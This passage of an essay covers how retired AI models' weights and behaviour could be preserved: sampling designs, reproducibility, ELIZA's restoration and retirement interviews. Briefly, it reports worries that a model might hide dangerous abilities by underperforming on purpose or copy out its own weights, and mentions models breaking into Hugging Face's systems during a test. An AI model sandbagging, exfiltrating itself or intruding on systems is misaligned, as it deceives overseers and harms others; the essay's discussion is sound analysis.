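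Engineers can remove much of this variation. Yuan and colleagues wrote software that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. This change slowed a test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one in each test.

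These fixes don't carry over to new equipment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may still give a different result, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver updates as another possible cause. An archive that promised exact replays would have to keep the original type of GPU and the original software working, or find a way to imitate their rounding.

Quantisation is a coarser and more deliberate form of rounding. To save memory and money, a provider stores each weight in perhaps 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which the software rescales for each block of weights. Unlike batch effects, quantisation changes the model in the same way for every user, and providers don't have to announce it. In autumn 2026 Joanne Jang, who once led OpenAI's model behaviour team, joked on X that the company might have quantised its Astra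 model, 量子位 reports. Outsiders can check for such changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a provider's outputs over time to detect a switch to a cheaper or less precise version. The paper examines token probabilities, which can show a numerical change before it alters the wording.

### Which differences matter for character

Most rounding differences should matter much less for a study of character than for an exact rerun of an experiment. At temperature 0, a lead of one hundredth of a percentage point decides whether the model writes "have" or "know". At temperature 1, switching between the two setups changes each word's probability by about three percentage points. Unless such shifts favour one kind of reply, they should largely cancel out when a researcher averages over many replies and prompts. The differences may also be trivial, as in the Feynman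 replies, since Queens is in New York City.

This is an argument rather than a finding, since Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy and length, not tone or refusals. They also warn that averages over random samples can vary between setups, especially with small sets of questions, and they advise running the model many times and reporting error bars. *Stochastic CHAOS* also favours studying the whole distribution of a model's outputs over fixing a single answer. Very long conversations need extra caution because an early difference in wording has more time to change the conversation's direction.

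A wrong system prompt, a faulty chat template or heavy quantisation can push many replies in the same direction, and averaging over more replies doesn't correct this. The exact text of the system prompt and chat template fits in a small text file, along with the sampling settings. An archivist with little time should therefore save these and record the precision before worrying about spare GPUs.

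### How restorers brought back ELIZA

Restorers have already done this work for a much simpler program, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It is usually considered the first chatbot. His 1966 paper printed its DOCTOR script, the rules that made it talk like a psychotherapist, but not the program that applied them, so other people wrote their own versions. Bernie Cosell's, in the Lisp language, spread over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner. In 1977 a magazine printed Jeff Shrager's short BASIC version, which hobbyists copied for decades. Computer scientists wrongly believed for about 50 years that the original was written in Lisp, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025).

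In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers and found a printout of the original code, with an early version of the script attached, and many previously unseen conversations. Weizenbaum had edited many of the conversations by hand, so a historian with only those transcripts could not be sure how much of the wording was ELIZA's.

The printout was nearly complete. It lacked some features that the 1966 paper described, so it came from a slightly different version. Scanning software couldn't read it well, so two members of the team typed out most of the 2,600 lines of program and supporting code. Several functions that the program needed were missing. One, LETTER, appeared in no manual. The team worked out from the surrounding code that it sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote a replacement. They also found a single-character error that had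 made the program crash before it could reply to the user's first message.

ELIZA also needed its original computing environment. It had run on an IBM 7094 under CTSS, an early operating system that let about 30 people share the machine. David Pitts had already written an emulator for the 7094 and got CTSS working on it in the early 2000s. On 21 December 2024 Rupert Lane announced that ELIZA was running again. About 96 per cent of the code was unchanged from what the team had found.

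The team checked the restored program against the one conversation in the 1966 paper. They used the script from that paper because they had no conversation recorded with the scripts attached to the code. The program reproduced the published dialogue except in two places, both involving a feature missing from the printout. In one, the team had to change "I'm depressed" to "I am depressed" to avoid a garbled reply.

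Running the program also showed things that the published conversation had not. If a user typed a number, as in "you are 999 today", ELIZA crashed. Lane and colleagues say they would have struggled to find this fault by reading the code. They left it unrepaired because they wanted the program to stay as close as possible to what they had found. Weizenbaum had also mentioned in a single passage that users could teach ELIZA, without explaining how. The code contained a full teaching mode, and the team used it to teach the program to answer "hi", change the answer, and then give the new rule priority over the one for "my".

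The restorers could rebuild missing functions because people can read 2,600 lines of code and see how the parts depend on each other, but nobody could fill in a missing block of a language model's weights that way. The hardware problem may be easier for language models, at least for research on character. The weights of Qwen3-235B take up about 470 gigabytes in BF16, so running them will always require a substantial machine, but it needn't imitate the original GPUs exactly. Engineers could rewrite the calculations for new equipment and accept small rounding differences. They would still need a record like the 1966 dialogue, with prompts, settings and replies, to check their work.

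### Who could hold a retired model's weights?

ELIZA survived because Weizenbaum's papers went to an archive. Outsiders can't deposit a closed model because they have never had a copy. Kim points out that nobody can keep an old version of a hosted model indefinitely, as a programmer can with a software library. Closed commercial models make up 77.7 per cent of the mentions in the biomedical papers that Wolfrath and colleagues collected.

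Johnson and Obradovich addressed this problem in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, published in Nature Communications in November 2024. They recognise that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, and ask developers and policymakers to weigh it against the value of preserving the technology's history and letting scientists compare versions. According to vale.rocks, they suggest several options. Governments could ensure that developers aren't penalised for keeping old models available. Developers could run old models on request and charge users for access and monitoring, which would discourage people without a serious purpose. A public body or other third party could host many old models and spread the costs. Developers could also release the weights openly.

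vale.rocks finds the suggestions reasonable but unrealistic. The essay doubts that the law will change, and asks why a company would keep a model that might embarrass it. Paid access would favour rich institutions, and a company could turn away a journalist who was investigating it. A third-party host might not find enough demand to cover its costs. vale.rocks thinks open release would preserve the most, but expects developers to refuse because old models may still contain techniques that competitors could use.

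Since then, people have repeated the call more often than they have acted on it. In April 2025, in the magazine Inside Higher Ed, Thomas Padilla urged archivists to rethink digital preservation before AI systems disappear, according to *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025), a post on a blog for archive students. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its weights. OpenAI's dedicated capacity for paying customers comes closest to access at the user's expense.

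Campaigners for GPT-4o have gone furthest in asking for open release. In February 2026 a petition asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. By 11 October it had 472 signatures, according to 量子位, while an older petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT had 23,930. The campaign's supporters mostly want to use the model rather than preserve it for research.

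In July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It argued that OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 had rated the model low-risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. That report predates the version the coalition wants. The low ratings also don't cover the harm alleged in several lawsuits, that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. The coalition also asked that, if OpenAI hadn't decided about release, it at least promise publicly not to delete the weights.

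On 7 October, a campaigner who posts on X as BlueBeba published the latest proposal, "GPT-4o archival open weights". BlueBeba wants OpenAI to adopt an archival policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. OpenAI would not have to keep serving the model. BlueBeba is not asking for the training data, the training process, internal tools or post-training methods, and compares the request to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI calls GPT-4o too outdated to keep but treats it as too valuable to release. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign by 11 October, and was due to shut down the oldest GPT-4o snapshot, from 13 May 2024, on 23 October.

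Open release would let researchers study the model's internal activity, which an API doesn't show, and would let many institutions keep copies. But the weights alone would not bring back everything BlueBeba values. Around 9 October, BlueBeba used GPT-4o for a live conversation over video and praised how it followed movements and jokes. Such a conversation also depends on software that streams sound and pictures to the model and back. An archival release should include whatever is needed to run the model as people used it, starting with the tokenizer, chat template and system prompts.

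A custodian could also hold the weights without publishing them. Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have publicly offered to help form a foundation that would look after retired models while protecting developers' trade secrets. A commenter on vale.rocks' essay also suggested a central charitable foundation, doubting that any leading developer would release old models under an open licence. A foundation would need the developer's cooperation. It would also need money for engineers as well as storage, because someone has to keep old code working as GPUs and software change. And it would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

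### When a model may be too dangerous to keep

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises an objection centred on the risk that preserved weights could be stolen. He accepts that there is a considerable case for Anthropic's policy, and thinks the value of old models to researchers is fairly uncontroversial. But he worries that developers may not know what the models they have promised to keep can do. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, and a capable model might hide them by performing badly on purpose. He notes that since GPT-4, people have often kept discovering new abilities in a model for months after its release.

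The abilities Häggström has in mind include designing biological weapons, breaking into computers and self-improvement. A company that discovered them in a released model would have to shut it down quickly, and he pictures data centres with sprinklers full of petrol. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. He finds such a case plausible, so he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

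A reader commenting under the essay replies that the company could move the weights to a high-security site with no network connection, where safety researchers could study how the dangerous behaviour arose. After a fixed period, the company could delete the weights permanently.

Offline storage is a good defence against an AI system copying the weights over a network, and it makes remote theft much harder. It doesn't stop an employee with physical access, but a company could encrypt the files and divide the key among several people. The expiry date is harder to accept for an archive, because its users may not have been born yet. A fixed date for reviewing the danger would serve them better, since abilities that are alarming now may be commonplace in a decade.

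Häggström's argument is strongest for exceptional models. Most retired models do not have abilities that would justify burning down a data centre, and newer public models will often have overtaken them. But security and preservation do conflict, because archivists protect digital files by keeping copies in several places, and each extra copy of a dangerous model is another target. Open release makes this conflict most severe, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

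### What "the lifetime of the company" leaves out

Anthropic has promised to keep its weights for at least its lifetime as a company. If it failed, the weights would presumably be among its assets, and a buyer might have no duty to keep a promise made in a blog post. If another company absorbed it, people could disagree about whether its lifetime had ended. Historians may also become interested only much later. MIT stopped using CTSS in the early 1970s, and nobody found the ELIZA printout until 2021. The most direct remedy would be to name a successor in advance, such as a national library or a foundation, and agree on what it would receive and when researchers could use it.

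The promise is also hard to check while the company exists. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer could delete a model without anyone finding out. It proposes a cryptographic method called proof of retrievability. When the developer archives a model, it registers a fingerprint of the file. It then regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that it still holds the matching file. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the file's contents, and the developer makes no new copies that could be stolen. The post estimates that storing a model for 30 years, with backup copies, would cost about $10,000.

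The post acknowledges that a developer could register a file full of zeros and keep that instead of the model. Someone independent would have to confirm that the registered file is the model the public used, perhaps by running it and comparing its replies with old ones. This is easiest when the model is released, and the post suggests that developers could publish the first proof then. The fingerprint could also cover the tokenizer, chat template, system prompts and serving software, which would add very little to the cost.

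## Which slices of behaviour should represent a model?

Only people who hold a model's weights can sample its behaviour after it is retired. Everyone else has to collect samples before then, and the picture they get depends on which contexts they choose. The museum and the law library in the earlier example were two slices of one model's behaviour, and each gave a wrong idea of the whole. A slice can also be a task, a group of users or a period. An archivist first has to define the set of contexts to sample from, which statisticians call the sampling frame.

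The table compares five designs.

| Design | What it captures | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from real use | What users usually met | Uncommon contexts and rare replies | The customers' habits look like the model's |
| Draw balanced across kinds of context | Behaviour in each kind, however uncommon | Any kind that nobody listed | Uncommon behaviour looks common |
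| Fixed prompts for every model | Differences between models | Whatever the prompts don't bring out | Developers may train later models on the prompts |
| Long open-ended conversations | Changes over many turns | Breadth, because each one takes so long | The other speaker shapes the result |
| Deliberate search for rare behaviour | Extremes | How often they occur | The model looks stranger than users found it |

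### Drawing at random from real use

For a closed model, only the developer can sample at random from everything users sent. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues came close to this in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), taking one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details and a language model sorted the messages into categories, so the researchers never read them. Only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned programming, 1.9 per cent relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent games and role play.

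Consumers were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the 1.9 per cent about relationships and personal reflection amounts to about 50 million. But an archivist who drew 1,000 messages at random would expect only 19 of that kind and four involving games or role play. The sample would provide little evidence about the kind of conversation many #keep4o campaigners cared about.

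The study also left out business and education plans, logged-out users, people who said they were under 18, anyone who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable, but they probably remove some unusual behaviour. For example, people may be more likely to delete a conversation that upset or embarrassed them.

For an archive, the main limitation is that the categories describe what users wanted rather than how the model answered. They also cover every model ChatGPT was running at the time. An archivist can use a study like this to decide how much weight to give each kind of context, but must get the replies from somewhere else.

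Anthropic's equivalent is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tried on a million Claude.ai conversations. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group for analysts. This produced thousands of groups, including debugging code, interpreting dreams and running tabletop role-playing games. An archivist could use such a list to decide which kinds of context to sample.

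Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, because their descriptions might identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues say this makes it unsuitable for finding rare behaviour. Clio would probably discard conversations with a companion that one user had shaped over many months.

### Conversations that users share

Outsiders can find the model's actual replies in public collections of conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. The first million conversations came with timestamps and each user's state and country, and a later release has 4.8 million. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that people shared through a browser extension, according to *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023). Users presumably picked exchanges they found funny, useful or impressive,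 so the model probably seems livelier there than it usually was.

WildChat users are unusual too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared them with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The topics and purposes of WildChat conversations most resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users, probably because people reached WildChat through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. The later WildChat data also includes huge batches of prompts built from identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which look more like a program's requests than a person's. *Trust No Bot* (2024) notes that WildChat's data collection method may attract people with sensitive or disallowed requests.

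Donated histories avoid some of these problems. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their ChatGPT history, and for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to donate theirs. The 138,000 conversations run from December 2022 to January 2026, and their metadata includes the model used. Most of the conversations took place before anyone asked for them, so the donors were less likely to be performing for researchers than WildChat users, who knew from the start that they were sharing their conversations.

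Donors are still self-selected. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and 61 per cent of the donors were men. A separate study of donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), cautions that its results apply to active, digitally literate users reachable through the crowdwork platform Clickworker, not to whole countries.

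Such studies may not leave an archive either. On the advice of their ethics board, Karnam and colleagues will delete their dataset within three years of finishing the project. A lasting collection would need donors to consent to much longer storage.

### When the mix of uses changes

A sample from a model's first month and one from its last could differ even if the developer never changed the weights, because what people use the model for can change. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to existing users changing how they used it. On Copilot, by contrast, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals changed very little and new users altered the mix of uses.

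Timing also matters within a single week. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that personal conversations make up about 35 per cent of Claude chats on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, but Anthropic now samples continuously.

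By the time a developer announces a retirement, some users will have moved to a newer model and others will be saying goodbye to the old one. It would be better to take small samples throughout the model's time in service than to wait until then.

The places where people use a model also change, and a sampling frame made up only of chats would miss much of what Claude now does. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai had fallen from 24 per cent of traffic in November to 19 per cent in February, as coding work continued to move to the API. By June the company was warning that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used its models. When people write a blog post with Claude in a chat or in Cowork, an application for longer tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where the model works more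 independently, the median session for the same job contains one human message.

### How balancing changes the numbers

A balanced draw takes a set number of samples from each kind of context, however common it is. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled users this way, taking about 250 who had been active on one day, 250 active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days, because a simple random draw would have produced mostly occasional users.

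Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's use is coding, 9 per cent is advice and 1 per cent is open conversation with no particular task. The trait of interest is its tendency to make whimsical asides.

| Kind of context | Share of use | Conversations with an aside | Contribution to the rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Advice | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Open conversation | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |
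| All use | 100% | | 1.95% |

The trait's rate in use is the sum of w_k × t_k, where w_k is the share of use in slice k and t_k is the trait's rate there. This comes to 1.95 per cent. An archive with 1,000 conversations of each kind would have asides in 10 + 50 + 600 = 660 of its 3,000 conversations, or 22 per cent.

The lower figure is the right one for questions about what people experienced. The higher one is useful for comparing models whose customers differ. A second model could have the same three rates, but with 40 per cent of its use in coding, 10 per cent in advice and 50 per cent in open conversation. Its rate in use would be 30.9 per cent, almost 16 times the first model's, although the two behave identically in each kind of context. Weighting the three contexts equally would give 22 per cent for both models.

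However, the 22 per cent depends on how the list divides behaviour. If the archivist split open conversation into playful and philosophical kinds, each with a rate of 60 per cent, the equal-share figure would rise to 31.5 per cent. It is therefore safer to quote the separate rates than their average.

An archive therefore has to record what share each kind of conversation makes up, both in the sample and in real use. Someone who found the 3,000 conversations without these shares might report that the model made whimsical asides in 22 per cent of its conversations, which is about 11 times the rate in real use. With the shares, the same person could easily calculate the correct figure. The archive should also date the shares. If open conversation grew from 1 to 5 per cent of use at the expense of coding, the rate of whimsical asides in real use would rise from 1.95 to 4.31 per cent without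 any change in the model.

Balancing makes the estimate for open conversations much more precise here, with only a small loss of precision in the overall rate. A random draw of 3,000 conversations would include only about 30 open ones, so the estimate of 60 per cent would have a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of about 9 percentage points. A balanced draw with 1,000 open conversations reduces this to about 1.5 points. The standard error of the overall rate, after reweighting, rises only from 0.25 to 0.29 points. For a general record of character, a balanced draw with documented shares looks like the best starting point, provided the developer will disclose them.

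### The same prompts for every model

AI Brown and AI Koditex, the two collections by Milička and colleagues, are the most developed example of a fixed set of prompts. The English prompts come from BE21, a corpus of 500 excerpts of recent British English compiled by the linguist Paul Baker. It follows the design of the Brown Corpus, a 1960s collection of American English that covered many genres in planned proportions. Milička and colleagues chose BE21 because it is varied and modern, but old enough that people probably wrote all of it.

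The Czech prompts come from Koditex, a corpus with a similar design. The linguists kept only written texts, took one sample per source and left out translations in case a machine had helped with them. They included Czech because most people aren't native speakers of English, while most models are trained mainly on English text.

The first 500 words of each English excerpt serve as the prompt. The researchers hold back the next 1,500 or so to compare the human author's text with the model's continuation. The design is fixed, and it is also balanced because the excerpts span many genres of published writing, though it isn't balanced across the things people ask a chatbot to do.

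The collections cover models from five companies. OpenAI's range from davinci-002 to GPT-4.5. Anthropic's are Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's are Gemini 1.5 Pro and experimental versions of Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash. The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, are open-weight. The models produced one continuation per excerpt at each temperature setting, which the linguists capped at 1,400 tokens for older models and 4,096 for newer ones. There is one set of continuations for each combination of model and settings, making 32 English sets, averaging 864,000 tokens, and 28 Czech sets, averaging 768,000.

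The metadata records the model, temperature, system prompt and time of generation, and the author, title, genre and year of the source text. Researchers can download the raw responses, plain text, a cleaned version or a version with grammatical labels. For the cleaned version, the linguists removed refusals and openings such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation". They left the openings in the raw files because, although a nuisance to someone studying vocabulary, they are valuable to someone studying a model's persona. Unusable output, such as Llama's attempts at Czech, is in a folder labelled "Failed". The collections are stored in a Czech research repository under permanent identifiers, and the scripts are public, so others can extend the collections.

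Milička and colleagues prioritize closed models partly because anyone can generate text from a stored open-weight model later, when computing takes less energy. They regret missing the original GPT-3 and instead used davinci-002, a later base model with similar characteristics. They generated text from GPT-4.5 in May and June 2025, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the preview from its API. They plan to keep adding models to what they call a "museum of large language models".

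Using the same prompts throughout makes differences between models easy to see. The phrase "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in AI Brown and never in BE21. It comes almost entirely from chat models, whichever company made them, and hardly ever from base models. The linguists suspect that such phrases spread because developers train their models on text from other models. The system prompt can also change the results. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5 Turbo continued all 500 English texts when it had only a short instruction, but refused 7 per cent of them under ChatGPT's longer prompt.

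Even here, one comparison is hard to interpret. The linguists generated GPT-4o's Czech texts at temperature 1 in July 2024 and at temperature 0 in May 2025. The later set has 965,000 words and the earlier one 558,000, while the two English sets, both from summer 2024, are almost the same size. The difference in size between the Czech sets may come from the temperature, a higher length limit, or a new snapshot behind the undated name "gpt-4o". Readers can spot this problem only because the linguists published the generation dates.

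For a study of character, the main weakness is that nobody talks to the model, so it doesn't give advice, respond to a joke or deal with someone who is upset. Fixed prompts can also become less useful once they are public. Milička and colleagues note that companies often train on well-known tests, which makes a model's answers to them unrepresentative. An archive could reduce this risk by keeping some of its prompts private for a few years.

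### Long conversations

Donated chat histories suggest that short prompts leave out a lot. The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 in WildChat and 2.6 among a sample of WildChat's heaviest users. Donors' conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.2 hours in WildChat, presumably because donors came back to old conversations. The standard deviations for donors are 17.8 turns and 199 hours, so a few very long conversations pull up their averages.

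An archivist can sample a model's behaviour by conversation or by turn, and sampling by turn gives long conversations more weight. Suppose that 99 conversations have two turns each and one has 200. A randomly chosen conversation has a 1 per cent chance of being the long one, while a randomly chosen turn has about a 50 per cent chance of coming from it, because it contains 200 of the 398 turns. Either method is valid, but the record has to state which one the archivist used.

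Long conversations also show where a model's suggestions lead people, which a single reply cannot. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose over time from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent. Conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion also became longer. What a model tends to suggest doing next is part of its character.

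An archivist who deliberately records long conversations has to decide who or what will talk to the model. People are realistic but slow, and no two will say the same things. A script allows exact comparisons but can't react to what the model says. A second model is cheap to run and does react, but its own character affects the result. Infinite Backrooms, an online collection of AI models talking to each other at length, has this problem. Milička and colleagues don't count such collections as proper corpora, because the collections lack a systematic method. Anthropic's retirement interviews are also extended conversations, though they cover a narrow range of subjects.

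An archivist could learn more from each long conversation by stopping it at several points and sampling the next reply many times at each. With the earlier turns held fixed, the archivist can estimate how often the model would have answered differently. Judging by the published work, nobody has yet built an archive this way.

### Searching for rare behaviour

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of replies, the chance that it appears in none of n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 replies, the chance of not seeing it in 1,000 samples is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, an archivist needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,995 samples. For any small p, the number needed is roughly 3 / p.

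Each set of 500 texts in AI Brown would have a 61 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand samples. A single example isn't much to study, and collecting 50 would take about 50,000 samples.

The formula assumes independent samples, and reusing a few prompts doesn't provide them. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a behaviour and the others never do, 1,000 different prompts chosen at random will miss it 37 per cent of the time. Ten random prompts sampled 100 times each also give 1,000 replies, but they will miss it 99 per cent of the time. Adding prompts is therefore a better way to find behaviour that depends on context than sampling more replies to each prompt.

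In practice a behaviour's probability varies from prompt to prompt. If it is p_i for prompt i, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × ... × (1 − p_n)

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce a rare behaviour often account for much of its total probability, and that the highest probability for any one prompt rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. In one group of tests, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. While a model is still running, an archivist could use this method to estimate what a small sample had probably missed. However, the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the sample, and they don't provide examples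 of the behaviour.

Finding each example of a behaviour with probability p takes 1 / p samples on average, so researchers may want to provoke the behaviour instead. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion short replies from a small Qwen model, 50 million for each of 20 WildChat prompts, and labelled them for seven simple behaviours, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. This gave them unprovoked examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They then tested whether methods that need less compute, such as adding a system prompt that encourages the behaviour, produced similar examples.

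Their measure compares p_S(y), the probability of a reply y among the model's genuine examples, with q_S(y), its probability among the examples a method produces. The average of log(p_S(y) / q_S(y)) over genuine examples is high when the method leaves out kinds of reply that the model gives. The average of log(q_S(y) / p_S(y)) over the method's own examples is high when it produces replies the model would rarely give. Both averages are zero if the two distributions match.

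None of the methods was accurate without using many model runs. Prompting gave poor matches, which barely improved beyond about 100,000 runs. Training the model further on genuine examples eventually worked better, but each example took 1 / p runs to find. In one comparison, this training scored 3.1 and 4.3 on the two averages after 3.7 million runs, while prompting scored 25.1 and 25.2 after 19,000. Xun and colleagues studied only one small model and replies of at most 50 tokens, but they expect methods that fail in this simple setting to do worse in harder ones. Provoked examples can therefore show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but may be a poor guide to what that behaviour looks like when nobody asks for it.

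### Does rare behaviour reveal more than typical behaviour?

A serious objection to an archive of mostly typical replies is that unusual behaviour may reveal more about a model's character. People often judge someone's character by a single act under pressure, and a biographer might give more space to one night than to 20 years at the office. Models from different companies may fix the same bug in nearly the same way, so a single strange conversation could show more of what was distinctive about one of them than 10,000 coding sessions.

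The objection is right about uncommon contexts. In the invented example, whimsical asides are rare in use only because open conversation is rare. In that setting the model makes them 60 per cent of the time, so they are as much a trait as its restraint when coding. In a real case, from Beckmann and Butlin's work, Qwen came to claim consciousness after a long exchange of a kind few users would ever have. A random draw from use will probably miss behaviour like this, but a balanced draw or a set of long conversations can pick it up.

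The objection is much weaker for replies that are rare even when the context stays the same. A biographer has to interpret a single act because nobody can put a person in the same situation 100,000 times, but an archivist can give a model the same context repeatedly and count how often each reply appears. A reply that appears once in 100,000 attempts is mostly due to chance, and another model might have been just as likely to produce it.

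Some events belong in an archive even if they happened only once. Xun and colleagues mention the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in 2026. Historians will want the full record of that incident, as they would for any serious accident, even if the models would behave differently in most repetitions of the test. Odd failures can be worth keeping too. At a temperature of 1, davinci-002 often answered Czech prompts with something close to nonsense poetry, and Milička and colleagues included it as a historical artefact.

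The archive should store rare material separately, so that nobody averages it in with the rest, and should record how many attempts it took to get each item. Two examples in 40,000 tries at a stated prompt are evidence of how often the model gave that kind of reply. A screenshot saved because it was astonishing shows that the reply was possible, but nobody can work out how often the model would have given it without knowing how many ordinary replies came before.

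## Can a model's own testimony represent it?

An archivist who wants to know how often a model jokes or refuses can count the jokes and refusals in a collection of its replies, or ask the model. Anthropic does the latter in its retirement interviews, and Anima Labs has done it on a much larger scale.

The model's answers are both reports, which can be true or false, and samples of how it behaves when somebody asks it about itself. A false answer shows that behaviour just as well as a true one. In the notation used earlier, the interview is one context c, and its transcript is a single draw from P(y | c).

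### What happens in a retirement interview

Anthropic interviews the model about its development, use and deployment in one or more special sessions. It sees the resulting report as the counterpart to the alignment and welfare assessments it carries out before release. A welfare assessment looks for signs that a model has preferences or experiences that might matter morally.

A model doesn't remember its deployment, because conversations with users leave its weights unchanged. Anything it says about those users comes from its training data, stored notes if it has any, or the interviewer. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3, staff told the model about its deployment and how users had responded, and the model then reflected on this information. A later reader would need that briefing to interpret the reply.

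For the same reason, staff don't have to wait until a model is about to retire to interview it. They could put the same questions to the same snapshot hundreds of times in the month of release. If the context were identical, the answers would come from the same distribution as those in a final interview. The main advantage of waiting is that staff know more about how people used the model, so they can brief it better.

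### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic piloted the interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reports that the model was generally neutral about its retirement, and that it asked the company to standardise the interviews and do more for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page.

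Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests asking Claude to review the conversations a user most appreciated and write instructions for itself. A different model then describes the old model's manner from transcripts. An archive could keep such descriptions alongside the old model's account of itself, since the two may conflict.

Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic quotes it as being "at peace" with its retirement while hoping that its "spark" would endure in some form. It also asked whether preservation could be scalable and equitable. It expressed interest in exploring subjects it was passionate about and in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside replies to users.

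Anthropic first says it acted on the model's "request for an ongoing channel". Later in the same announcement, it says that staff suggested a blog and the model agreed enthusiastically. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, a sceptical news report, also separates these two steps. Both of Anthropic's descriptions can be accurate, but they give different impressions of how much of the idea came from the model. The full transcript would show what staff offered and how firmly the model had asked for anything.

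Anthropic calls the interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences and warns that the specific context, the model's confidence that the interaction is legitimate, and its trust in the company can all bias its answers. Doubts about legitimacy would be reasonable, because Anthropic has tested models with fictional scenarios in which they faced replacement, and a real retirement notice may look much the same to the model.

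Six more models left Anthropic's API between Opus 3's retirement and late November 2026: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.5 Haiku, 3 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 was due to follow on 30 November. Anthropic's promise of a report should cover all of these except 3.7 Sonnet, whose retirement the company announced a week before making that promise. No report or transcript for any of them appears to be public, and in October 2026 Anthropic's commitments page still described only the Sonnet 3.6 pilot. The interviews may well have taken place, since the company promised to preserve the reports rather than publish them. For now, outsiders have a short summary for one model and a few quotations from another.

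### The Still Alive interviews

Still Alive, a project by Anima Labs, is a published archive of transcripts of interviews with 14 Claude models about the prospect of their own deprecation. Anima Labs' *field briefing* (2026), dated 11 May, reports about 630 interviews on deprecation, the end of an instance, and continuation. An instance is a single running copy of a model, such as the one taking part in a conversation. A model might answer calmly about the end of a conversation but anxiously about the withdrawal of the whole model.

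The interviewers, whom Anima Labs calls auditors, had "radically different" dispositions. The label on one Opus 4 session, which Fiora Starlight quotes in her essay for the group, consists of the model's name, the words "minimal" and "direct", and "r0". This suggests that the group varied the interviewer's manner or instructions and how the subject came up, and repeated each combination.

The briefing also mentions 20 axes, presumably the scales used to code each session, and a grade for whether the interview was adequate. The briefing's link to the results includes only sessions graded "pass" or "marginal".

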